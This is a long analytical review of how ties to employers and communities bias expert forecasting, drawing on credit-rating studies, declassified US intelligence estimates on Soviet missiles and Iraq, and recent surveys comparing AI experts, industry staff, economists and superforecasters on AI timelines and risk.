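Credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, allow a closer check because more than one agency often rates the same company. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings of companies they were about to join with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose two agencies have always given a company the same rating, and one raises it shortly before its analyst goes to work for that company. If the company's finances had really improved, the other agency should have raised its rating too.

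Cornaggia and colleagues found that departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. They found no sign that these analysts did the same for other companies they covered, so the analysts weren't just lenient in general. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the company's credit quality. If the analysts had learned anything useful from their contacts at the company, it did not improve their ratings.

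Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about analysts' hopes of a future job. Kempf followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009 on securities backed by pools of loans. Investment banks put these securities together and sold them. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank that did this work, and 13 percent joined one whose deals they had personally rated.

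Kempf judged accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected a rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts couldn't protect their own records. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78 percent more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank, which suggests that banks wanted people who were good at the work.

To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more accurate, Kempf used events that changed an analyst's chance of being hired but had little to do with the analyst's talent. These included a sudden change in how many people the banks wanted to hire and the departure of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products. When the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent.

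Kempf also found some favouritism. Optimism about a bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimism in general didn't help analysts get hired. According to ProMarket, a publication on economics and regulation, an earlier version of the research found that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse during their last year at Moody's.

Kempf's measure of accuracy compares analysts at the same agency who rated similar products at the same time, so it cannot detect errors they all shared. If everyone at Moody's had been too optimistic about mortgages, the comparison would not have shown it. The period includes the financial crisis, for which many people partly blamed inflated ratings, so an analyst could have been the most accurate at the agency and still badly wrong. A study that ranked AI forecasters only against others in the same community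 would have the same weakness.

Kempf and Cornaggia et al. disagree less than they first appear to, since both accept that analysts sometimes favour a specific future employer. Kempf adds that a wider job market can reward accuracy, because many banks can see an analyst's record and all want competent staff. The risk of bias is greater when an analyst has one employer in mind, especially shortly before moving there. Similarly, FDA committee members with ties to a single company favoured it more clearly than those with ties to several, although that difference was statistically uncertain.

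### When ties informed and when they flattered

School ties were most useful when insiders had specific news that the public would soon learn. Before Regulation FD, the premium was 1.44 percent a month for smaller companies, which usually get less public attention, roughly twice the figure for all companies. When tied analysts upgraded a stock, most of their advantage appeared between 60 and 250 days later. They seem to have known about developments already happening, such as rising profits or a coming takeover.

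Analysts with ties to a company were more likely to flatter it when the news was bad, when executives could see who had written the forecast, and when the analysts wanted something only that company could offer, such as access or a future job. The analysts in these studies were biased even though anyone could check their records within a year, so fast feedback limits flattery but does not prevent it.

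Some questions about AI resemble those that financial analysts face. A friend at a laboratory may know how the next model performs on a benchmark, and an outside expert who hears about it could make a better forecast for the coming months. But nobody at the laboratory knows when AI will match human professionals at most of their work. Insiders therefore probably have less useful information to share about the more distant future, while an expert's goodwill towards them need not shrink. If so, an expert's good record on next year's models is weak evidence that the same contacts improve a forecast for 2040.

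Long-range AI timelines also lack the feedback that gave Moody's analysts a reason to be accurate. A bank could check how an analyst's past ratings had turned out before offering a job, but a laboratory interviewing the professor who forecast 2031 can't yet check whether she was right. Laboratories mostly hire for technical skill, so her forecast may not matter to them. If it does, they know whether they like the forecast but have no record of accuracy to weigh against that.

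## The documentary record of intelligence estimates

Stock analysts can read a company's accounts and soon learn from the market whether they were right. Intelligence analysts forecast programmes that a foreign government is hiding, and may wait years to find out. Outsiders who forecast AI have a similar problem with models that laboratories haven't released. The US government has declassified many old intelligence forecasts, so historians can see what each agency predicted before the facts came out.

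Intelligence analysts have ties to the organisation or policymaker they serve, much as AI experts have ties to the AI industry. An Air Force intelligence officer has colleagues, friends and a career in the Air Force, and forecasts the threat that will justify its budget.

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal strategic analysis that US intelligence agencies produce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. Senior officials or congressional leaders usually request one. As the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes, an officer of the National Intelligence Council then sets the questions, and analysts from several agencies write a draft. The agencies negotiate the wording. Any that still disagree can dissent from all or part of the estimate, according to a declassified CIA paper. During the Cold War, dissents usually appeared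 as footnotes naming the official who disagreed. Because negotiation blends the agencies' views into one text, these footnotes are often the only record of their separate forecasts.

### Five hundred missiles, then four

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That November, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Politicians soon warned of a "missile gap".

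Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. Air Force analysts had predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they thought a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists found tail numbers ending in 0 to 4 in photographs of the planes, but none ending in 5 to 9, so the batches were probably of five. Kaplan writes that when it became clear the bombers weren't coming, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to a different weapon.

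The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs the agencies expected to be on launchers. The February 1960 figures come from the estimate itself, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The August figures are in an internal memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the rest are in Bird and Bird's collection.

| Forecast | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | Later count |
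|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| August 1960, for mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961, for mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

The Air Force's August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was the least accurate, at 50 times too high. The CIA's was more than 37 times too high, and the Army and Navy's more than 12 times. In February of that year, however, the agencies had shared most of their error. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was then only 45 launchers above the Army and Navy's, which was itself 136 too high.

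The Air Force's dissent that February was about Soviet intentions. The Air Force agreed with the other agencies about what Soviet factories could produce, but thought the Soviet leaders were seeking "decisive military superiority", whereas the majority thought they would settle for a substantial force. The disagreement therefore grew with the time horizon. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the majority's range, but its figure for mid-1963 was 640, compared with the majority's 350 to 450. Longer-range forecasts depended more on the agencies' beliefs about Soviet intentions, and long-range AI timelines probably depend on prior beliefs in the same way.

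Hardly any evidence constrained those beliefs. In early 1960 the Air Force reluctantly handed over its list of suspected launch sites, and a joint working group assessed about 95 locations. It could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. A CIA analyst calculated that a programme of the predicted size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that US intelligence was missing the evidence. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

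Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel spying for the West settled the dispute over Soviet missile strength. In September 1961 the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

Bird and Bird aren't surprised that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, which stood to gain from them. But the Army and Navy also had an interest. They competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would have weakened its case for thousands of missiles. The Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb. His low opinion of Soviet engineering misled him about the bomb, but it may have helped him judge the missile force more accurately.

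British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and made better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, but they did poorly on medium-range missiles. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecasts were still far too high. According to Kaplan, even the agency's sceptics assumed that the Soviets intended to build a force for attacking the United States. That shared belief could produce most of the error even in analysts with no loyalty to the Air Force.

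For an Air Force officer, the budget, old friendships and hopes of promotion all favoured a high estimate. Since the documents give no way to separate these influences, they don't show how much the social ties contributed.

### What the Air Force's friends heard

Kaplan describes one claim that spread through a social tie. Thomas Lanphier had been executive assistant to Stuart Symington when Symington was Secretary of the Air Force. By 1958 Symington was a senator, and Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Lanphier told Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, and the two men took the claim to Allen Dulles, the agency's director.

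Dulles ordered an investigation, which found no support for Lanphier's claim. The Soviets had tested six ICBMs, and Lanphier's sources in the Air Force had probably also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington still told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were wrong. He was preparing to run for president, which gave him a reason to believe the claim besides his trust in Lanphier, his former aide. A modern disclosure form would have required Lanphier to declare his job at Convair, but not required Symington to declare that the two had worked together.

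After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so analysts at RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, received only the Air Force's figures or higher ones from Strategic Air Command. To be careful, RAND's strategists tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets would attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this was more than reasonable. They didn't know that some agencies were predicting only 50.

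The RAND analysts could have thought independently and still been wrong, because everyone who briefed them was biased in the same direction. An AI policy institute that learned about unreleased models from only one laboratory would have a similar problem. It could test a range of assumptions and still miss the ones that better-connected people considered plausible.

### The aluminium tubes

Forty years later, the agencies again overestimated an adversary's hidden weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, they said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the US-led invasion in 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor an active nuclear programme.

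Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes from Hong Kong. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for ordinary rockets. The estimate presented the CIA's view as its main judgment and recorded the dissents.

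The CIA's supporters argued that nobody would need such high-quality tubes for a cheap rocket. Engineers outside the agency replied that unskilled rocket builders might copy a foreign design as exactly as they could because they didn't trust their own judgment. The estimate also said that Iraq had agreed to pay a premium. But an American manufacturer had quoted the Department of Energy a higher price than Iraq's for the same tubes. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, which recounts these arguments, calls the department "the only consistent bright spot".

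The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available to the agencies had indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The Energy Department's experts had therefore been right about the tubes, but the department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's bureau declined to accept that conclusion.

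The Senate committee blamed "group think". Analysts assumed that Iraq had forbidden weapons, so they treated ambiguous evidence as proof and explained away contrary evidence. The committee also found that analysts based some judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty in them.

A presidential commission reported in 2005 that intelligence from a few sources had appeared to come from many. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims turned out to be false. His debriefings had produced almost a hundred separate reports. The president's daily intelligence briefing added to the impression of many sources by repeating the same material under new headlines. This repetition resembles the double counting in DeGroot's model.

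Intelligence analysts saw more suspicious activity in satellite images of chemical sites in 2002 and inferred that production was rising, but the satellites were also photographing those sites more often. If laboratories publish more results, AI forecasters could all make the same mistake and interpret the extra announcements as faster progress.

### Pressure or shared belief

Before the 2003 invasion, the White House wanted evidence against Iraq, so analysts may have told it what it wanted to hear. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the prewar intelligence assessments with what inspectors found. It suspected that policymakers' views began to influence the intelligence agencies unduly during 2002, when the assessments became much more alarming.

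Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that shared belief explains the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons better than political pressure does. He points out that foreign intelligence services also thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, even in countries whose governments opposed the war. He also notes that the CIA mostly resisted when officials pressed hard for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The agreement among services is weaker evidence than it seems, because they exchanged reports. For example, German and American intelligence agreed partly because both relied on Curveball, a German source.

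In *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), Richard Betts, another political scientist, is similarly forgiving about the analysts' conclusion. Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, so a responsible analyst in 2002 could hardly have declared that it had none. In his view, the analysts' main fault was failing to make clear how much of their case they had inferred from past behaviour.

Joshua Rovner puts more weight on politics in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need to win over domestic opponents. This would explain why the estimate became more certain as the administration prepared the public for war. In his account, analysts can come under this pressure without having friends in the White House.

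These explanations are compatible. Shared belief better explains why almost everyone thought Iraq had weapons, since many of them had nothing to gain from saying so. Pressure may help explain the excessive confidence. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, but it relied heavily on what the analysts said. People can badly underestimate their own bias, as the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment did.

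### How close analysts should be

American intelligence officers have argued for decades about how close they should be to the people they advise. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the office that wrote the estimates, made the classic case for separation in a 1949 book. Davis explains in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent wanted analysts to have their own institution because he saw no other way to keep their analysis from being swayed by a boss's wishes and fears. But Kent thought too much distance was the greater danger, since analysts who don't know what policymakers are deciding can't write anything useful to them. As a compromise, he proposed keeping the organisations separate and having analysts constantly seek policymakers' guidance.

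Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who also taught at Yale, reviewed Kent's book and wanted much closer contact between analysts and policymakers. He thought Kent was too preoccupied with prediction and treated the future as a tape already printed, which analysts only had to read out. He wanted analysts to say which factors would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power in France, and how outsiders could influence those factors, rather than predict the date.

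Kent became more wary of contact with policymakers later in life, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with them would begin to "serve power rather than truth". Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Davis taught a course for CIA analysts at the time, and his students regularly invoked Kent's name to resist Gates. The argument continues, for example in fp21 (2023), which considered a model in which analysts and policymakers share an office.

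Davis, who served under Kent, thinks the two doctrines can be combined. He draws on long experience, but neither he nor the people he describes measured which arrangement produced more accurate forecasts.

These two cases don't clearly show that analysts forecast better when they are further from policymakers. The Air Force's analysts worked inside the service that wanted the missiles, and their forecasts were the worst. But in 2002 the CIA, which belonged to no policy department, was wrong about the tubes, while two departments' own intelligence offices were right. An analyst's distance from policymakers may matter less than what her own policymakers hope to hear. The State Department's leaders were less eager for war than some others in the administration, which may have made it easier for its analysts to dissent.

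### Outsiders chosen for their views

After the missile gap, the estimates erred in the other direction. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. By the mid-1970s critics were accusing the agency of complacency. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, write competing assessments from the same secret evidence.

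Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the best-known panel, which assessed Soviet aims. Its report stated that the organisers had picked members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel said that the Soviets might have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they built fewer than half that number. It also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, treating the missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

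Team B reasonably complained that CIA analysts assumed Soviet planners thought like Americans. But a later CIA review found that the agency's estimates from the mid-1970s onwards had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so Team B was urging the CIA to raise forecasts that were already too high.

The members were independent of the CIA but much less independent of one another, and several soon campaigned together for higher defence spending. Replacing a panel of AI laboratory insiders with their fiercest critics would run the same risk, because choosing members for their conclusions creates a selection effect whichever side does it.

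### A sample that nobody chose for its failures

Historians study the missile gap and Iraq because the forecasts failed. A correct forecast that a government will survive the year doesn't prompt an inquiry. Studying famous failures can therefore show how an error spread, but not how often analysts err or whether those with closer ties err more.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, also collected ordinary forecasts, from nearly seven years of reports by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were excluded because they were too vague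 to mark clearly right or wrong, and a few more for other reasons, leaving 1,514.

The analysts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of these cases. Their average squared error was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.240. When Mandel and Barnes added the vague cases back with partial scores, the error rose only to 0.090. The average forecast was within about one percentage point of how often the events happened, so the analysts showed almost no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate probabilities, though errors that suited different officials could still have cancelled out in that average.

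The analysts were, if anything, too cautious. Events they considered very likely happened more often than they predicted, and they were most cautious on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend every judgment to managers and sceptical readers encouraged this caution. That would be a point in favour of some contact with policymakers, but their study had no comparison group of analysts who did not face such scrutiny.

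Easy questions don't seem to explain the result. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found very good accuracy. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

Mandel and Barnes didn't measure the analysts' ties to policymakers or give outsiders the same questions, so their study can't show whether closeness helped. The numerical probabilities also appeared only in internal drafts, and the finished reports could have been worded more tactfully. The study does show that people who work inside government can forecast well, at least up to about a year ahead. A short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the CIA was looking less than a year ahead in August 1960 when it predicted 150 launchers. The Canadian analysts were mostly forecasting observable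 events, such as wars and elections, while the CIA was trying to count missiles it couldn't see.

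## Surveys that compare AI experts by employer and community

Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts but never gave outsiders the same questions. In recent surveys about AI, company employees, academics, policy researchers and superforecasters have answered identical questions. These surveys cover where respondents work and sometimes whether they belong to a particular community, but not who their friends, co-authors or former students are.

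### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety researchers mostly work on keeping powerful systems under control, while AI ethics researchers study present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They searched about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences for keywords typical of each field, used a language model to discard false matches, and kept 6,442. They then linked coauthors, excluding people with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors.

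Of the links between these authors, 83.1 percent joined people in the same camp. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would have been around half if authors had paired up regardless of camp.

Part of the 83.1 percent comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They labelled each author by the keywords in all of that author's papers, including joint ones, so two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety camp. Someone with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would be on both records. Half of the authors had keywords from both fields.

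The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this concentration reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. Their clearest sign of separation is that chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

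Companies might form a third cluster. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work 2 percent more often than papers with other funding did. The difference is small, and the data predate most of the AI companies' recent growth.

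Gnewuch and Ruas also cite earlier research in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. At that rate, most academics at such institutions must have former colleagues in companies. Grouping survey respondents by employer would therefore be a poor way to measure how close they are to industry.

### How LEAP recruited its experts

The largest comparison by employer is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. At least one round was completed by 339 experts, who could earn $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, and typically spent 44 minutes on each survey.

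The institute wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at companies that build leading models, and researchers at policy institutes. The table shows how many people on each list took part.

| List | People on the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
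| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The institute also invited 172 people whom invited experts had recommended. It required them to meet the criteria for one of its lists or to have over 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates), a rule that excluded only seven of those who enrolled. Citation counts are some evidence of competence, but they don't measure how close someone is to the person who recommended them.

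These recommendations are rare evidence of the experts' social ties. If the institute recorded who recommended whom, it could check whether an expert's forecasts are closer to those of the people she recommended than to those of other experts in the same job. Such agreement could come from homophily as easily as from influence, but comparing employers would not detect either.

The people who replied also differed from those who didn't. Twenty-eight percent of respondents had links to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of the people invited. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of them work on preventing AI catastrophes. Staff at the leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the people invited but only 8 percent of respondents.

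A survey published in 2014 had a similar imbalance. Murphy and colleagues note that experts in theoretical AI were both more likely to respond to it and more worried about AI's effects.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by reweighting, which gives more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Answers from experts with links to effective altruism counted roughly half as much as before, and answers from experts at leading laboratories counted about twice as much. The reweighting barely changed the headline results.

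That is reassuring about the panel's overall forecasts, but it doesn't show that effective altruists agree with the other experts. Suppose effective altruists gave an event a 40 percent chance on average and the other experts gave it 20 percent. The panel's average would be 25.6 percent before reweighting and 22.8 percent after, so a 20-point disagreement would change the average by less than three points.

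Reweighting also assumes that the laboratory staff who answered resemble those who didn't. If the people with the most inside knowledge don't answer because they are busy or bound by confidentiality, giving their colleagues double weight won't capture what they know.

### Thirty-two differences in 408 comparisons

The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts, grouped by current job. Murphy and colleagues compared each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts of AI's progress and spread. Only 32 of these 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent, were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

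The 12 extra differences mean little because the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, with several dates and percentiles for each, so a few unusual respondents could produce many significant results. Murphy and colleagues conclude that an expert's field doesn't explain why experts disagree. They say this casts doubt on the popular idea that company employees are more optimistic about AI's progress than economists.

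They also acknowledge that real differences are harder to detect between small groups. They measure a gap by drawing one person at random from each group and taking the chance that the first forecast faster progress minus the chance that the second did. The average gap was 16 points between experts and the public, and 9.8 points between experts and superforecasters. For two groups of 76, a standard formula gives about a 40 percent chance of detecting a 16-point gap on any one forecast, and about an 18 percent chance of detecting a 9.8-point gap. The real chances were lower because not everyone answered every round.

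The total number of significant differences is more informative than any single comparison. If every pair of groups differed as much as experts and superforecasters do, about 73 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. Large differences across all the groups are therefore unlikely. A difference between one pair, such as industry employees and economists, is harder to rule out. If the other five pairs produced only the 17 false positives expected by chance, that pair would account for the other 15 significant differences, out of its 68 comparisons.

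This evidence is useful for comparing employers, but much less useful for studying social ties. A professor with four former students at AI laboratories and a colleague with none would both be classed as computer scientists, and any difference between their forecasts would be treated as ordinary disagreement within the group. The industry group also combines people at very different distances from the most advanced work. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

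The policy group includes staff from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, and from AI Now, which focuses on present harms and the power of technology companies. If these two circles influence their members' forecasts in opposite directions, the effects could cancel out in the group's median.

The result is some evidence against a strong effect of social ties. Economists probably have fewer friends at AI companies than the companies' employees do, so if closeness greatly changed people's forecasts, the two groups' forecasts should differ. However, their forecasts could also be similar because both groups may rely on the same benchmark results, company announcements and well-known forecasters, which would make their errors correlated.

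### Company leaders and the median expert

The experts' forecasts did differ from those of the leaders of the top AI companies. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years.

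LEAP's experts considered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, independently develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts gave 23 percent to this scenario and 28 percent to a slow one in which AI is a useful assistant.

The 23 percent is a forecast of the share of LEAP's panelists who would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. It is easy to misread as the chance of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute changed the wording of its report after readers pointed out the problem.

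The leaders never answered LEAP's questions, so no one can measure the gap precisely. Its cause is also unclear. Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also have to attract investors and staff, and either could affect their forecasts. Selection probably matters too, because people who expect AI to take decades are unlikely to found a company to build it. The leaders also volunteered their forecasts in interviews and posts, which may matter because volunteered statements at FDA meetings reflected speakers' financial ties more consistently than committee members' votes did.

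The industry employees on LEAP's panel broadly agreed with the other panelists, so working for an AI company doesn't seem to be enough to make someone forecast like its leaders. But only 20 panelists worked for the five best-known companies, too few to show what most of the staff there believe.

The gap doesn't measure the leaders' bias either, because the experts could be wrong instead. Murphy and colleagues note that both experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament significantly underestimated AI's progress by 2025, so the median expert isn't a neutral standard.

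### Forecasts about the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also compared groups in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Their final sample, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, had 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

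The study pools the industry staff and policy researchers as "AI experts" in most results, so it can't isolate the effect of working for a company. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth.

| Group | Around 2030 | Around 2050 | Around 2050, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
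| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups nearly agree about 2030. They disagree most when asked to assume that AI will surpass people at most mental and physical tasks within a few years. Under that assumption, the AI experts expect growth to be about 1.5 times as high as the economists do.

The AI experts seem to believe that AI will change the economy more than the economists expect, for better and worse. Goodwill towards the industry would lead people to expect good results from AI, which fits the experts' growth forecasts but not their other forecasts in the same scenario. They forecast unemployment of 8 percent in 2050, compared with the economists' 6 percent, and a median household income of $95,000, compared with $100,000. Their belief in larger changes could still come from their colleagues and friends, or it could be what drew them to the field.

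Karger and colleagues found bigger disagreements within groups than between them. Among the economists, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1 percent of the total variation in forecasts of growth in 2030, while disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The two kinds of disagreement can't be fully separated, because two economists could picture different AI systems when they read the same scenario.

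If that finding is right, a friend at a laboratory would help an economist forecast growth only a little. The friend may know how good the next model is, but economists' disagreements are mostly about how quickly businesses adopt new technology and whether displaced workers find other jobs. Any advantage from knowing insiders should therefore be greater for forecasts of AI's capabilities than for forecasts of its economic effects.

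### Extinction risk and effective altruism

LEAP's first rounds covered capabilities, science and everyday use. Groups have differed more on whether AI will kill everyone, a question those rounds did not include.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster and spent four months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups had hardly moved closer together by the end.

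Forty-two percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts included specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the share among AI experts may have been higher or lower.

Meetups could explain the gap even though most people in both groups had never been to one, because a minority can move a median a long way when opinions are widely spread. Suppose every attendee gave an estimate above 3 percent, and non-attendees in both groups held the same range of views. The median expert's estimate would then be higher than those of about 86 percent of non-attendees, while the median superforecaster's would be higher than those of only about 55 percent. When estimates range from nearly zero to near certainty, those two medians could easily be 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

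This calculation shows only that community membership could account for the whole gap. The experts also knew more about AI, and superforecasters may habitually give low probabilities to unprecedented events. A fairer comparison would be between attendees and non-attendees with the same expertise.

The failure to converge is hard to interpret too. If the experts knew something the superforecasters didn't and could explain it, four months should have been enough to share some of it. The superforecasters may have found the experts' arguments weak, or discounted them because they saw the experts as part of a movement. The experts also kept their friends and colleagues throughout, so any influence from those ties would have continued.

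Superforecasters aren't a perfect control group either. Some attend the same meetups, and they also form a community with its own habits and respected members.

The organisers of these surveys also belong to the network they are studying. Open Philanthropy, which has close links to effective altruism, helped to pay for LEAP and paid for the Chicago study. LEAP counts a person as affiliated with the movement if their employer has ever had funding ties to it, so the institute's own staff would probably qualify. LEAP publishes detailed rules for settling its questions, which limits how much these ties could affect the results, but the funding may still affect which questions the institute asks and who agrees to answer them.

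### Whether membership or belief comes first

One person might become worried about AI by spending time with worried people. Another might read a book about AI risk alone, become alarmed, and then look for others who take it seriously. A survey taken years later would not distinguish between them. A third person might join their community for a reason unrelated to AI, such as an interest in global poverty, and change her mind about AI after hearing her friends discuss it.

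LEAP's measure makes this harder to determine because it counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as affiliated with effective altruism. People usually choose that work because they already think the danger is serious, so the measure of affiliation partly reflects the belief that affiliation is supposed to explain. Murphy and colleagues deliberately chose broad criteria to get an upper limit on how many of the experts had links to the movement.

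Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at what the groups believe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

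| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Academics and industry employees differed by at most 0.43 points on each of the nine statements, although most academics, unlike industry employees, don't depend on companies for their income. Like LEAP's results, this suggests that employer matters little. Safety researchers differed from both groups by more than a point on all four statements in the table, which suggests that membership of the safety community may matter a good deal.

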